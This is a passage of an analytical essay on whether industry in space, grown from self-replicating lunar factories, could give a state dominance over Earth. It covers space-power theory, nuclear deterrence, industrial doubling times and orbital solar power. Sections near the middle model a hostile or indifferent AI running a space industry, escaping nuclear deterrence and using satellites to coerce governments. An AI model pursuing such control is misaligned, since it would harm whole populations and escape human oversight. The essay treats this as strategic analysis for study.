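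Even so, cheap hardware in orbit would help with some military tasks more than others. With more satellites, a state could watch the ground continuously instead of every few hours. Cheap weapons in orbit would add less, since a nuclear-armed rival already faces the threat of destruction and still refuses demands. The biggest change would be in control over who can reach space, because a state that could build armed satellites by the thousand could replace lost satellites and keep enough overhead to watch every launch site.

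Such a fleet might stop missiles as well as keep rivals out of space. Satellite launch rockets and long-range missiles both begin with a few minutes of powered climb, so satellites that could reliably shoot down the rockets might also shoot down the missiles. The leader would then have Graham's shield as well as Dolman's blockade, and its rivals' threat of retaliation would be much weaker. Without the shield, the leader could shut others out of space but would still have to fear their missiles. Bleddyn Bowen, a theorist of space power, argues more generally that command of space does not equate to command of Earth (Bowen (2020), in *War in Space*).

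### Deudney's case for staying out

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that a state which fully controlled orbit could dominate Earth. Most people who believe this want their own country to take control, but Deudney sees it as a reason for nobody to try. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that space enthusiasts have misjudged the effects of going to space so far. He counts ballistic missiles as space weapons because they travel through space, and concludes that the main military result has been to make nuclear war faster and harder to avoid.

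Deudney expects expansion into space to add dangers. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can in principle steer one towards it. Settlements on other worlds would probably become independent in time, and some might turn hostile to Earth, which lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well. A single power in command of orbit would be a world government that nobody had chosen and no outside state could check. Deudney would keep the satellites that monitor Earth, give up large-scale expansion, and put arms control first.

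Deudney and Dolman both conclude that orbit could give command of Earth, but their findings are not independent. Dolman writes that Deudney's analysis of geopolitics "pervades" *Astropolitik*, and both men reason from the shape of the Earth's gravity and the routes out of it. They disagree about whether anyone could be trusted with such power. Dolman relies on the United States to police orbit firmly and fairly, and expects other states to tolerate that because American dominance of the seas and the air has been good for trade. Deudney thinks institutions would have to be strong enough to restrain whoever held orbit, and no such institutions exist.

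## The case that power on Earth decides

Sceptics have three separate reasons to doubt that a lead in space industry would let a state or firm dominate Earth. Machines that could build an industry in space could also build one on Earth, probably sooner. The owner of a space industry would still have cities within reach of a rival's missiles. And satellites have so far made armies, navies and air forces more effective without replacing them.

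### Growth on Earth comes first

In a comment on Stone's three-stage account, Davidson guessed that the economy on Earth could still grow by many factors of ten. If growth kept accelerating over that range, one country could gain a decisive lead before anyone had much industry in space. It would then be unclear how much the contest for the solar system added.

The first gains from AI also depend on human workers and existing firms, which only Earth has. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally builds with very small machines. The paper puts the gain from the first stage at about tenfold. Workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work, for a combined gain of twelvefold, which is rounded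 to ten. None of this can happen on the Moon, so a space programme would benefit only indirectly, through cheaper machines from Earth.

A space industry would also face Earth's supply bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Davidson thinks even a firm with far better AI would need many months to replace it. A seed factory on the Moon could probably make frames and solar panels long before it could make such chips. Until it could make them, its owner would depend on the same suppliers as everyone else.

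The *AI 2027* co-author who argued with Davidson about speed made a related point against Stone. Anyone with the technology for self-replicating industry in space presumably has it for the ground too, and everyone who has it will start immediately. The critic compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century, and therefore expected no long gap to open between parties with the same technology.

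Stone replied that a country far behind on Earth might still overtake the leader by turning to space. It might already have mines and factories there, or be willing to make an investment that others thought absurd. Its rivals might be too busy competing for survival, or might not notice a project that grew slowly and quietly. But Stone saw only about a 20% chance that anyone could disguise such a project, and doubted the disguise would last long. Another commenter thought the research needed would be larger than the Apollo programme, and therefore hard to hide.

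A better answer to the critic is that states with the same technology can have unequal access to space. Several states might have the machines while only one had enough rockets to launch them, and SpaceX's share of launches shows how uneven access already is. That state could then get ahead in space even if its rivals were equally advanced. But the rivals would put their machines to work on the ground, where a new factory can use existing roads, mines and power lines.

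The Earth-first argument shows that a country might not need space to dominate, but space could still matter if no one had won on Earth. Waste heat, a shortage of land or public opposition might slow growth on the ground before any country passed half of world output. Stone expects Earth to reach a limit of this kind eventually, and an industry in space could keep growing after that.

### Wealth in orbit and cities on the ground

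The nuclear objection applies even if the space industry becomes enormous. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why nuclear weapons weaken the link between a state's strength and its ability to command others. For most of history, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's people. With nuclear missiles, a state that is losing a war can still destroy the winner's cities.

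Schelling also distinguished deterrence (persuading an opponent not to act) from compellence (making an opponent do something). Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way visibly and may expect further demands. Dominating the world would take compellence on a huge scale.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when each side has nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, neither can protect its own people, even with a bigger economy or arsenal. The outcome of a dispute then depends on which side will run the greater risk, and a state defending its survival will usually risk more than one seeking an advantage.

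A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, put this objection to Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither country. If an economy 1,000 times larger is not enough, it is hard to see why an even bigger lead would be, unless the extra wealth could buy protection from nuclear attack.

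The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. Russia and the United States each had roughly 1,700 of theirs on missiles or at bomber bases. China kept most of its warheads in storage but was adding about 100 a year.

Even a very successful surprise attack would leave some of these weapons intact. If it destroyed 95% of Russia's 1,700 deployed warheads, 85 would survive. If defences then stopped four out of five, 17 would arrive. By the same calculation, six would arrive from a Chinese force of 600, assuming all were ready to fire. Few governments would accept the loss of six cities to win a border dispute. Submarines make a disarming attack even harder, since an American missile submarine carries around 90 warheads and stays hidden at sea for months.

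Industry in orbit would do little to reduce this exposure. If a million Americans lived in space, 99.7% of Americans would still live on Earth. Rockets launch from a few coastal sites in Florida, California and Texas, and the people who own and direct the industry live in ordinary cities. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay thought a country with most of its industry off Earth could treat a nuclear attack as minor. The industry might survive, but the government would be very unlikely to see the loss of most of its citizens as minor.

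Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked deterrence, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also have a large technological lead, and could probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. An *AI 2027* co-author had already suggested how large the technological lead might be. If progress ran 100 times faster than normal, six months would be worth 50 years of military development.

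The United States still can't reliably stop a large attack by missiles that Soviet engineers designed in the 1970s, although fifty years is a long time for most weapons. Defence against nuclear weapons is unusually demanding because even a few missiles getting through would be a disaster. Davidson's reply could still be right, since AI might lead to much better interceptors or to sensors that find submarines. But the reply makes dominance depend on defeating nuclear deterrence, which wealth alone would not do.

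Deterrence is also less useful for protecting a rival's share of space. A Russian threat to destroy New York is believable if American forces are about to overthrow the Russian government, but much less believable if American robots are mining an asteroid. A nuclear-armed state could therefore keep its territory and government while its share of the solar system shrank to almost nothing. The hostage argument counts strongly against the claim that a space lead would let its owner command Earth, but it gives rivals little help in keeping up in space.

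### An owner with little to lose on Earth

The argument so far assumes that the leader in space industry has people on Earth to protect. An AI system that ran the industry for its own ends might not care about any city on Earth, and missiles aimed at cities would then not deter it. A human owner who delegated the work to AI would still be vulnerable to that threat, as would a company whose staff and shareholders lived in Texas.

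Deterrence can rely on more than threats to cities. *Deterrence and Space Strategy* (Rice, 2023) proposes deterring attacks on satellites by combining punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, with denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. Rivals could still try denial against an indifferent AI by making themselves hard to coerce. They could also threaten something the AI did value, probably its machines in space or its computers on the ground.

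Such threats would work best early on. An industry that imported chips from Earth would suffer if a nuclear war destroyed the chip factories, even if its controller did not care about the people living near them. That restraint would disappear once the industry could make every part for itself. Its controller might then be able to threaten cities on Earth without having any of its own to lose, which is the clearest way the hostage argument could fail.

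Even then, the AI would not automatically be able to compel everyone. It would need weapons that could reach the ground, and governments would have to believe that obeying would spare them from destruction. Otherwise they would have no reason to obey. Nuclear-armed states might also use their weapons against each other, or against the AI's remaining facilities on Earth, before the industry became independent.

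### Orbit as a coast

Bleddyn Bowen's objection concerns what military forces in space can do. Bowen (2022), in *7 Principles of Space Warfare*, describes space as a "cosmic coastline" rather than the high ground or chokepoint that others see. Ships near a coast can support an army ashore, but guns and aircraft on the shore can also reach the ships. Satellites likewise support forces on the ground and are within range of weapons launched from there. The University of Leicester's *Spacepower on Earth's 'cosmic coastline' key to future large-scale conflicts, expert warns* quotes his view that events in orbit and on Earth "intimately affect each other".

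Bowen (2017), in *From the sea... to outer space*, defines command of space as the degree to which one side can use space or deny its use to another. He takes the idea from Mahan and the British naval theorist Julian Corbett. Opponents usually dispute that command. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book, Bowen points out that even a dominant naval power could not by itself decide the fate of states on land.

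Command of the sea matters more against an enemy that depends more on the sea, and the same should be true of space. Britain secured command of the sea at Trafalgar in 1805, but six weeks later Napoleon defeated the Austrian and Russian armies at Austerlitz. He stayed in power until his enemies' armies reached Paris in 1814. In the Second World War, Japan imported most of its oil and much of its food, so American submarines could do it enormous damage by sinking merchant ships.

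Bowen acknowledges that satellites let an army direct accurate fire over a large area, forcing its opponents to spread out to survive. But Bowen calls spacepower "primarily a supporting force" and expects governments to judge whatever happens in orbit by its effects on Earth.

The history of space law gives this view some support. Blount (2026), in *The Continued Entanglement*, argues that nuclear rivalry on Earth shaped the rules for space. Missiles on the ground could deter an attack, but bombs in orbit would have given so little warning that the first country to deploy them would have had an incentive to strike before its rival caught up. The superpowers banned such bombs in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, without any system of inspection.

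The United States and the Soviet Union then used satellites to make their mutual vulnerability more stable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, and each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. Blount notes that the treaty also forbade interference with those satellites. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in 2001. The two powers had agreed to these limits when neither had a decisive lead, and a country that was far ahead might see less reason to agree.

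Bowen's theory is also limited as a guide to a future space industry. He describes satellites as infrastructure that serves people on Earth, which is accurate today but might not describe a Moon full of factories that mostly supplied one another. He allowed in an early list of propositions, published in Defence-in-Depth's *Clausewitz in orbit spacepower theory and strategic education* (2015), that spacepower "may outgrow" its focus on Earth. In his 2017 article, he adds that strategic theory should help people think about war and is not meant to predict. Bowen gives good reasons to distrust the phrase "high ground", but he doesn't claim to have shown what an industrial power beyond Earth could or could not do.

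### Living without satellites

Stone takes the race for a Dyson swarm very seriously but is sceptical about what satellites could achieve by themselves. In 2026 he considered a hostile AI that controlled hundreds of satellites but had no forces or factories on the ground. He concluded that it could cause widespread disruption and exert some coercion but could not gain lasting control, because the systems it disrupted have backups and governments could find and destroy the satellites.

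The costs would be large but bearable for a rich country. Stone estimates that a complete failure of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Over a year, that would be a little more than 1% of American output. The COVID-19 pandemic cost nearly ten times as much per day. Less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite, and most of the rest travel through cables and other ground links.

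Some users of satellite timing and navigation have better backups than others. Stock exchanges use GPS to time their trades, but the big ones also have atomic clocks, and a good caesium clock can stay accurate enough without GPS for about eight months. The United States keeps a network of radio beacons so that aircraft can land without GPS. Mobile-phone networks are less prepared. Ships, remote farms and many Pacific islands have few alternatives to satellites, so the owner of a large satellite network would have more influence over them than over China or the United States.

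These estimates cover only civilian life, and armed forces would lose more. But a country's nuclear deterrent would suffer less than its army, because long-range missiles can steer with gyroscopes and, in some cases, by sighting stars.

Stone's imagined attacker can't replace the satellites it loses, so it gets weaker while governments recover. An owner with factories in orbit could keep sending out new satellites and prolong the disruption for years, but its opponents would spend those years laying cables and installing clocks. To control them permanently, the owner would have to supply something they couldn't replace or threaten more harm than they could absorb.

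## How soon space industry could outweigh Earth's

The economic case for dominance requires a space industry that is large compared with Earth's. How soon that could happen depends mostly on how fast the first machines multiply and when Earth's industry stops growing. The size of the first shipment matters much less, because landing ten times as many machines saves only the time needed for a little over three doublings.

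### How a seed factory works

At a seed factory on the Moon, excavators would scrape up regolith, the loose soil and broken rock that covers the surface, and carry it to a refinery. By weight, soil from the dark lunar plains is about 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium. The refinery would have to use heat, acid or an electric current to break the chemical bonds between the oxygen and the other elements. Printers and casting machines would shape the metals into frames, pipes and vehicle bodies. Other machines would turn the silicon into solar cells, and robots would assemble the parts. Part of the output has to be new solar panels, since every new refinery needs its own power.

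Lunar soil contains very little of some useful elements. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million, so extracting a tonne of copper would require processing some 70,000 tonnes of soil. Designers can often avoid such shortages, for instance by winding motors with aluminium wire. Computer chips are a harder problem, because making them takes very pure materials and a long series of precise machines that also contain chips. Engineers call the share of its own parts that a factory can make "closure". They call the imported remainder "vitamin parts", because the factory needs only small amounts of them but can't grow without them.

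### Two designs for the Moon

The best-known design came from a NASA summer study in 1980. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes the team's choice of a 100-tonne seed, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Its machines would spread over a disc 120 metres across, draw 1.7 megawatts from a roof of solar cells, and make another 100 tonnes of their own components in a year. The team called its numbers crude, and its power estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

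The team assumed the one-year replication time, as it had assumed the mass, and then checked that the machinery roughly fitted. That year is a working year, which equals two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. The factory would therefore take two calendar years to double.

In the same table, the factory's output depends heavily on how the machines cooperate. If each unit builds only its own copy, output doubles every year and reaches 51,200 tonnes a year after ten working years. If all the units work together on each new one, every addition starts contributing sooner, so output grows about 2.7-fold a year and reaches 1.2 million tonnes a year in the same time.

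The team also calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. A factory that used 84 elements, the mix in American industry in the 1970s, would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil to get them all. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply 90% of the mass, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%.

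It nevertheless aimed for a factory that could supply all its own materials and parts. The seed included a 7-tonne chip plant that would draw about 20 kilowatts, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The team had the chips of 1980 in mind. One of the machines that now print the most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, which is more than the entire seed.

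A later group at NASA looked for a way to land much less equipment. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) describes a plan that starts with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself. This equipment makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour, and people on Earth operate its robots by remote control. The first machines it builds are cruder than the originals and two and a half times as heavy. Each later generation builds better machines, while Earth keeps sending electronics. Chips are among the last imports, and the sixth generation needs no imports at all.

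"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" describes a slower and a faster case. In the slower one, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes become as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. If the industry then triples every year, as the paper assumes, it passes the energy use of the United States 11 years later. The paper warns that this has security implications, because the first nation to start would have a "perpetual lead in industrial power".

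Metzger and colleagues' timetable depends heavily on how fast a 3D printer can work. Their faster case assumes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that rate, one generation of machines could take ten years to make the next. They expected to solve this by using the printers to make moulds for casting parts, instead of printing the finished parts.

Cost would probably not stop a major power from developing space industry. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a follow-up to the model, estimates that developing the industry and keeping a lunar outpost beside it would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

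### What machines can do in late 2026

Engineers have made progress on the refining step. A team from NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources reported in July 2026 that it had mass-produced oxygen from simulated lunar soil for the first time (Tomaswick, *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, 2026). It melted the soil and passed a current through it. Other researchers used concentrated light to release water from real lunar soil, brought back by China's Chang'e-5 mission, and fed the water straight into further reactions (Space Daily, *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025*, 2026). Both groups worked on Earth, and they made oxygen and water, which are useful for breathing and propellant but fall far short of what is needed to build a second refinery.

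Power on the Moon is at a similar stage. Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, has designed a 20-metre solar tower for a base near the lunar south pole. Dossett (2026), in *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity*, gives its output as just over 10 kilowatts, so NASA's 1980 seed would need about 170 towers.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) considers a modest production network beyond Earth a credible project for "the next few decades". In its plan, robots can set up solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they can make the working parts inside, so expanding with imported modules is a useful middle stage. Full independence from Earth might require materials from beyond the Moon. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) includes a self-replicating lunar machine that needs some asteroid material to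 make everything required for a copy of itself. The paper favours nuclear fission over solar cells so that the machine can work through the night.

The other thing still missing is robot workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. He argues that hardware isn't the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but someone had to program every movement in advance. He thinks AI that could do all remote work could also control a machine.

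There are still few general-purpose robots to control. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made a year now. Production of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years. A lunar factory would also need robots much more capable than ones that can fold laundry, because they would have to repair one another for years in a vacuum, amid abrasive dust.

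### How fast automated industry could double

Binder estimates growth after full automation using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because they lack the workers to staff more factories. If robots could do the work, owners could put nearly all output into building more capacity. With the production methods of 2017, the economy would then double about once a year. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

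*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the longer version of this calculation, gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects and factories run no harder than today, the doubling time is just over two years. He regards these figures as conservative because they leave out any new technology.

The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few of the right machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates about five years if 13% of output goes into the automated sector, and about twelve if only 0.1% does. With 130 times less investment, the first doubling would thus take only a little more than twice as long, for the same reason that a lunar seed's initial size matters less than how fast it grows.

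Davidson's guess of about a year, in his essay for Forethought, is close to Binder's result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both assume full automation and Davidson commented on Binder's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a shorter time, based on the return on a single robot. A robot that pays for itself in under six months could earn enough to fund its own replacement and a copy, so the number of robots might double in months.

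Much faster growth would need machinery that nobody yet makes. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that power is the tightest limit. Running everything on present-day solar panels would lengthen the doubling time to about 17 months, because the panels take so much energy to make. Most of a panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder works out a much thinner design that lasts one year. A system of these panels, with storage and long power lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories and their delays, such a system could double in ten days to a month.

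Thin panels might do even better in space, where there is no rain and a collector in the right orbit is always in sunlight, although radiation would wear them out. But Binder's result covers only the power supply, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer because their supply chains are longer. One commenter on his first instalment expected chips to be the main bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. The problem would be much more obvious on the Moon, where a seed factory would have no chip industry to expand.

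Most economists expect much slower growth. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, but objects that it assumes AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities. A more sympathetic critique, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, predicts an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress, but still forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower than the explosive models do. Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that it may not.

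This disagreement matters even more for the Moon than for Earth. If 95% of the work is automated, an economy on Earth can use people for the rest, but a lunar factory would have to wait for a shipment or a remote operator.

### When Earth stops growing

Industry on Earth cannot grow without limit because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Nuclear fusion and fossil fuels add heat to what Earth already receives from sunlight (DSHR's Blog, 2026). In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani study this limit with simple economic and physical models, and hope their work can settle a long dispute between natural scientists and economists.

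Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use a little under 20 terawatts of energy. If waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, energy use would be about 60 times today's level, or almost six doublings. The extra heating would be 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. It might eventually warm the planet by another 2 °C.

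At today's pace of one doubling about every 30 years, Earth would take nearly two centuries to reach 1%. At one doubling a year, it would take six years. Growth could physically continue past 1%, and governments that accepted 2% would gain one more doubling.

Solar panels on the ground allow more energy use within the 1% limit because the land beneath them would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They still add some heat, since they are darker than most land. Suppose a panel absorbs 90% of the light and turns 20% into electricity, on ground that used to absorb 80%. It adds one unit of heat for every two units of electricity, so the limit allows about 120 times present energy use, or seven doublings. On pale desert sand, which reflects far more light, the advantage could disappear.

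Land is another limit. Binder estimates in the fourth part of his series that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would generate 6,000 terawatts, about 310 times present energy use. Reaching that level would take just over eight doublings and leave no room for farms, forests or cities, so Earth's practical ceiling is probably six to eight doublings away.

### When space industry catches up

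Suppose a state lands a 1,000-tonne seed at a time when all the machinery on Earth weighs 10¹⁰ tonnes, a round number chosen for the example. Machinery on Earth grows in step with energy use, doubles six more times and stops at 6.4 × 10¹¹ tonnes. The number of doublings n that the seed needs to match it comes from

1,000 × 2ⁿ = 6.4 × 10¹¹,

so n = log₂(6.4 × 10⁸), or about 29. At one doubling a year, the space industry reaches parity in 29 years. At one a month, it takes under two and a half.

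| Seed landed | Doublings to parity | One a month | One every 6 months | One a year | One every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 32.6 | 2.7 years | 16 years | 33 years | 65 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 29.3 | 2.4 years | 15 years | 29 years | 59 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 25.9 | 2.2 years | 13 years | 26 years | 52 years |

Existing plans could land a 1,000-tonne seed on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues estimate that each kilogram landed near a lunar pole requires four kilograms in low Earth orbit. The seed would therefore require 4,000 tonnes in orbit, or 40 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each. The world now launches that much in one to two years. If space industry doubled annually, landing ten times as much would bring parity with Earth's industry only about three years closer, while halving the doubling time would bring it almost 15 years closer.

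The calculation works only because industry on Earth stops growing. If industry on Earth and in space both doubled every year without limit, space industry would always be one ten-millionth the size of Earth's. Once Earth's industry has reached its ceiling, how it got there makes no difference, and slower growth in space only delays parity. If space industry doubled every 18 months, the 1,000-tonne seed would need about 44 years to reach parity.

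The need for imports from Earth could prevent parity. Suppose 5% of each new machine's mass has to come from Earth, and SpaceX achieves Musk's goal of launching a million tonnes a year, enough to land about 250,000 tonnes on the Moon. Those imports would support at most 5 million tonnes of new machines a year. An industry that doubles annually would reach that limit after about 12 doublings, when it weighed 5 million tonnes. Growing by only 5 million tonnes a year from then on, it would need more than 100,000 years to reach parity.

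To keep doubling annually until parity, the industry would have to cut its imported share to below one part in a million, or about 50 parts in a million if launch capacity also grew 64-fold. In Metzger and colleagues' model, too, the mass that Earth has to launch grows exponentially with the industry if the Moon never makes its own chips. A factory with 95% closure could therefore lead to a large lunar base, but only one with practically complete closure could rival Earth.

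The Moon would also run out of room. Parity in the example takes the equivalent of 6.4 billion of NASA's 100-tonne seeds, and the NASA team calculated that about 3 billion would cover the lunar surface. The industry would have to build upwards or move into orbit and out to the asteroids. Metzger and colleagues favour the main asteroid belt, partly because ice at the lunar poles is limited. But sunlight there is only about an eighth as strong as near Earth, and the first machines would take a long time to reach each new site.

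Mass is a rough way to compare the two industries, and comparing energy instead would give an earlier date. Solar collectors as light as those Armstrong and Sandberg proposed for Mercury would produce roughly 100 watts per kilogram at Earth's distance from the Sun. If such collectors made up a third of the space industry's mass, the industry would match Earth's 1,200 terawatts about four doublings before it matched the mass of Earth's machinery.

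### Years or decades

Some people expect industry in space to overtake Earth's soon after transformative AI arrives. To do so within a few years, it would have to double about once a month almost from the beginning, and existing designs fall far short of that rate. NASA's seed would need about 20 megawatts to copy itself in a month if it used the same energy per tonne, but only about 15 megawatts of sunlight would fall on its disc at noon. One of the smaller printers in Metzger and colleagues' design weighs 169 kilograms and would need about seven to ten weeks of non-stop work to print its own weight at the printing speeds of the time.

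Better technology could change both figures. NASA's seed uses about ten times as much energy per kilogram as an aluminium smelter, so there is a lot of room to reduce its energy use. But Binder's is the only detailed calculation that gives a doubling time of a month or less, and it applies to a power system on Earth.

Doubling times that shorten gradually are more plausible than doubling every month from the start. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, 29 doublings take about 15 and a half years, and the last takes about three months. If each takes 10% less, the 29 doublings take nine and a half years, but the last would have to take only 19 days.

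The count also starts only when a factory on the Moon can make practically everything it needs. Metzger and colleagues allowed about 20 years to reach that point with remote-controlled robots. Transformative AI might shorten that greatly by doing the engineering and running the machines, but it would still have to test them in lunar dust and wait for rockets.

On present evidence, "soon after" most plausibly means one to three decades after the first self-sufficient seed, or longer if chips still have to be imported. A much shorter time is possible, but it depends on technology that exists only in calculations.

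A leader might gain a good deal of power long before parity, though. After four doublings, an industry grown from a 1,000-tonne seed would outweigh all of today's active satellites combined. After fifteen, at about half the time to parity, it would weigh 33 million tonnes, which is only 0.3% of the example's figure for machinery now on Earth but nearly 3,000 times the mass of today's satellites.

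## Solar power from orbit as leverage

A space industry could start selling electricity to Earth long before it rivalled Earth's industry in size. Space-based solar power, which the engineer Peter Glaser proposed in 1968, means collecting sunlight in orbit, turning it into electricity and beaming the energy to receivers on the ground. A country that drew a fifth of its electricity from orbit would depend on whoever ran the satellites, who could stop the supply within seconds. How much this threat would influence the country's government depends on what other sources of electricity it could use.

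### From sunlight to socket

Most designs place the station in geostationary orbit, where the Earth's shadow covers it less than 1% of the time. Solar cells make electricity, which circuits convert into microwaves. A flat antenna made of many small elements sends the microwaves to the ground in a narrow beam. There a "rectenna", a wide mesh of small antennas and rectifiers, turns them back into electricity for the grid.

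Each step loses energy. *Space-Based Solar Power* (Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues, 2024), a study for NASA, estimates the losses for a station that delivers 2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors.

| Step | Share kept | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falls on 11.5 km² of solar cells | | 15.69 GW |
| Cells make electricity | 35% | 5.49 GW |
| Station adjusts the voltage | 90% | 4.94 GW |
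| Circuits make microwaves | 70% | 3.46 GW |
| Antenna sends out the beam | 90% | 3.11 GW |
| Beam crosses the atmosphere | 98% | 3.05 GW |
| Beam lands on the receiver | 95% | 2.90 GW |
| Receiver makes electricity | 78% | 2.26 GW |
| Ground equipment prepares it for the grid | 90% | 2.03 GW |

About 13% of the sunlight that hits the panels in orbit reaches the grid as electricity. Panels on the ground also lose most of their sunlight, so the extra loss from being in orbit occurs between the cells and the grid, where 37% of the cells' electricity gets through. The American reference design of 1978, described in the *SPS Concept Development Reference System Report*, was based on an efficiency of 61% for its microwave system. Engineers reached 54% in a small laboratory test in 1975.

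In return, the panels generate power day and night. Che, Liu and He calculated in *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization* (2025) that the better of NASA's two designs would produce nearly five times as much power per square metre of panel as solar panels on the ground.

### Why the antennas are so large

A beam of microwaves spreads as it travels, and a wider antenna makes it spread less. For a round transmitter of width D₁, the central spot on the ground has a width of about

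D₂ ≈ 2.44 λR / D₁,

where λ is the wavelength and R the distance. The two widths multiplied together therefore stay constant for a given wavelength and distance, a relationship that ISU's *Space Solar Power Program Final Report* (1992) treats as the basis for sizing the whole system.

At a frequency of 2.45 gigahertz, the wavelength is about 12 centimetres. From 36,000 km up, a transmitter 1 km wide makes a spot nearly 11 km wide on the ground. A 100-metre transmitter would make a spot more than 100 km wide, and a receiver 1 km wide would need a transmitter almost 11 km wide. Designers accept a large receiver to keep the transmitter small, because a square metre costs far more in orbit than on the ground. NASA's main design has a receiver 6 km wide, which by this formula implies a transmitter about 1.8 km wide.

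Shorter waves would shrink both antennas, but rain and air absorb more of them. Infrared lasers would need mirrors only a few metres wide, but clouds block the beam.

The same physics limits how strong the beam can be. At the centre of the spot, the intensity is

I = PA / (λ²R²),

where P is the transmitted power and A the area of the transmitter. *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) worked this out for 6.5 gigawatts sent from an antenna 1 km across and got 26 milliwatts per square centimetre, or 260 watts per square metre. Noon sunlight delivers about 1,000. The 1978 design set a ceiling of 230 watts per square metre, because a stronger beam might disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere.

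That is more than 20 times the usual safety limit for public exposure to microwaves, so nobody should live under the beam. But it would be a weak weapon, because it would heat a person in the open by at most about as much as the body's own metabolism does at rest, and a metal roof would stop it. The owner could not focus it more tightly by changing the software, since doubling the intensity takes twice the power or twice the antenna area.

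A fleet would be more dangerous than a single station. If fifty stations aimed at one spot, their beams would add up to about 11,500 watts per square metre, more than eleven times noon sunlight, and could kill people outdoors. Many designs need a guide signal from the receiver to keep the beam focused, but a hostile owner could build stations that worked without one. Buyers would have good reason to inspect the stations before launch.

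### What the electricity would cost

NASA's study is partly out of date, because it appeared in January 2024, before Starship had reached orbit. In it, Rodgers and colleagues estimated the cost of two 2-gigawatt systems that would start operating in 2050. One is a single 5,900-tonne station whose movable mirrors keep sunlight on its cells 99.7% of the time. The other is a set of five simpler flat stations, weighing 10,000 tonnes together, that generate power 60% of the time. Electricity would cost 61 cents per kilowatt-hour from the first system and $1.59 from the second, compared with 2 to 5 cents for nuclear and renewable power on the ground.

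Launch accounts for 71% of the first system's total cost of $276 billion. The study assumed $100 million per Starship flight, less a 15% bulk discount, and 12 refuelling flights for every cargo flight to geostationary orbit. It also assumed that the hardware lasts ten years, so the owner has to launch the whole station about three times in 30 years. With refuelling and replacement included, the 5,900-tonne station needs 2,321 launches.

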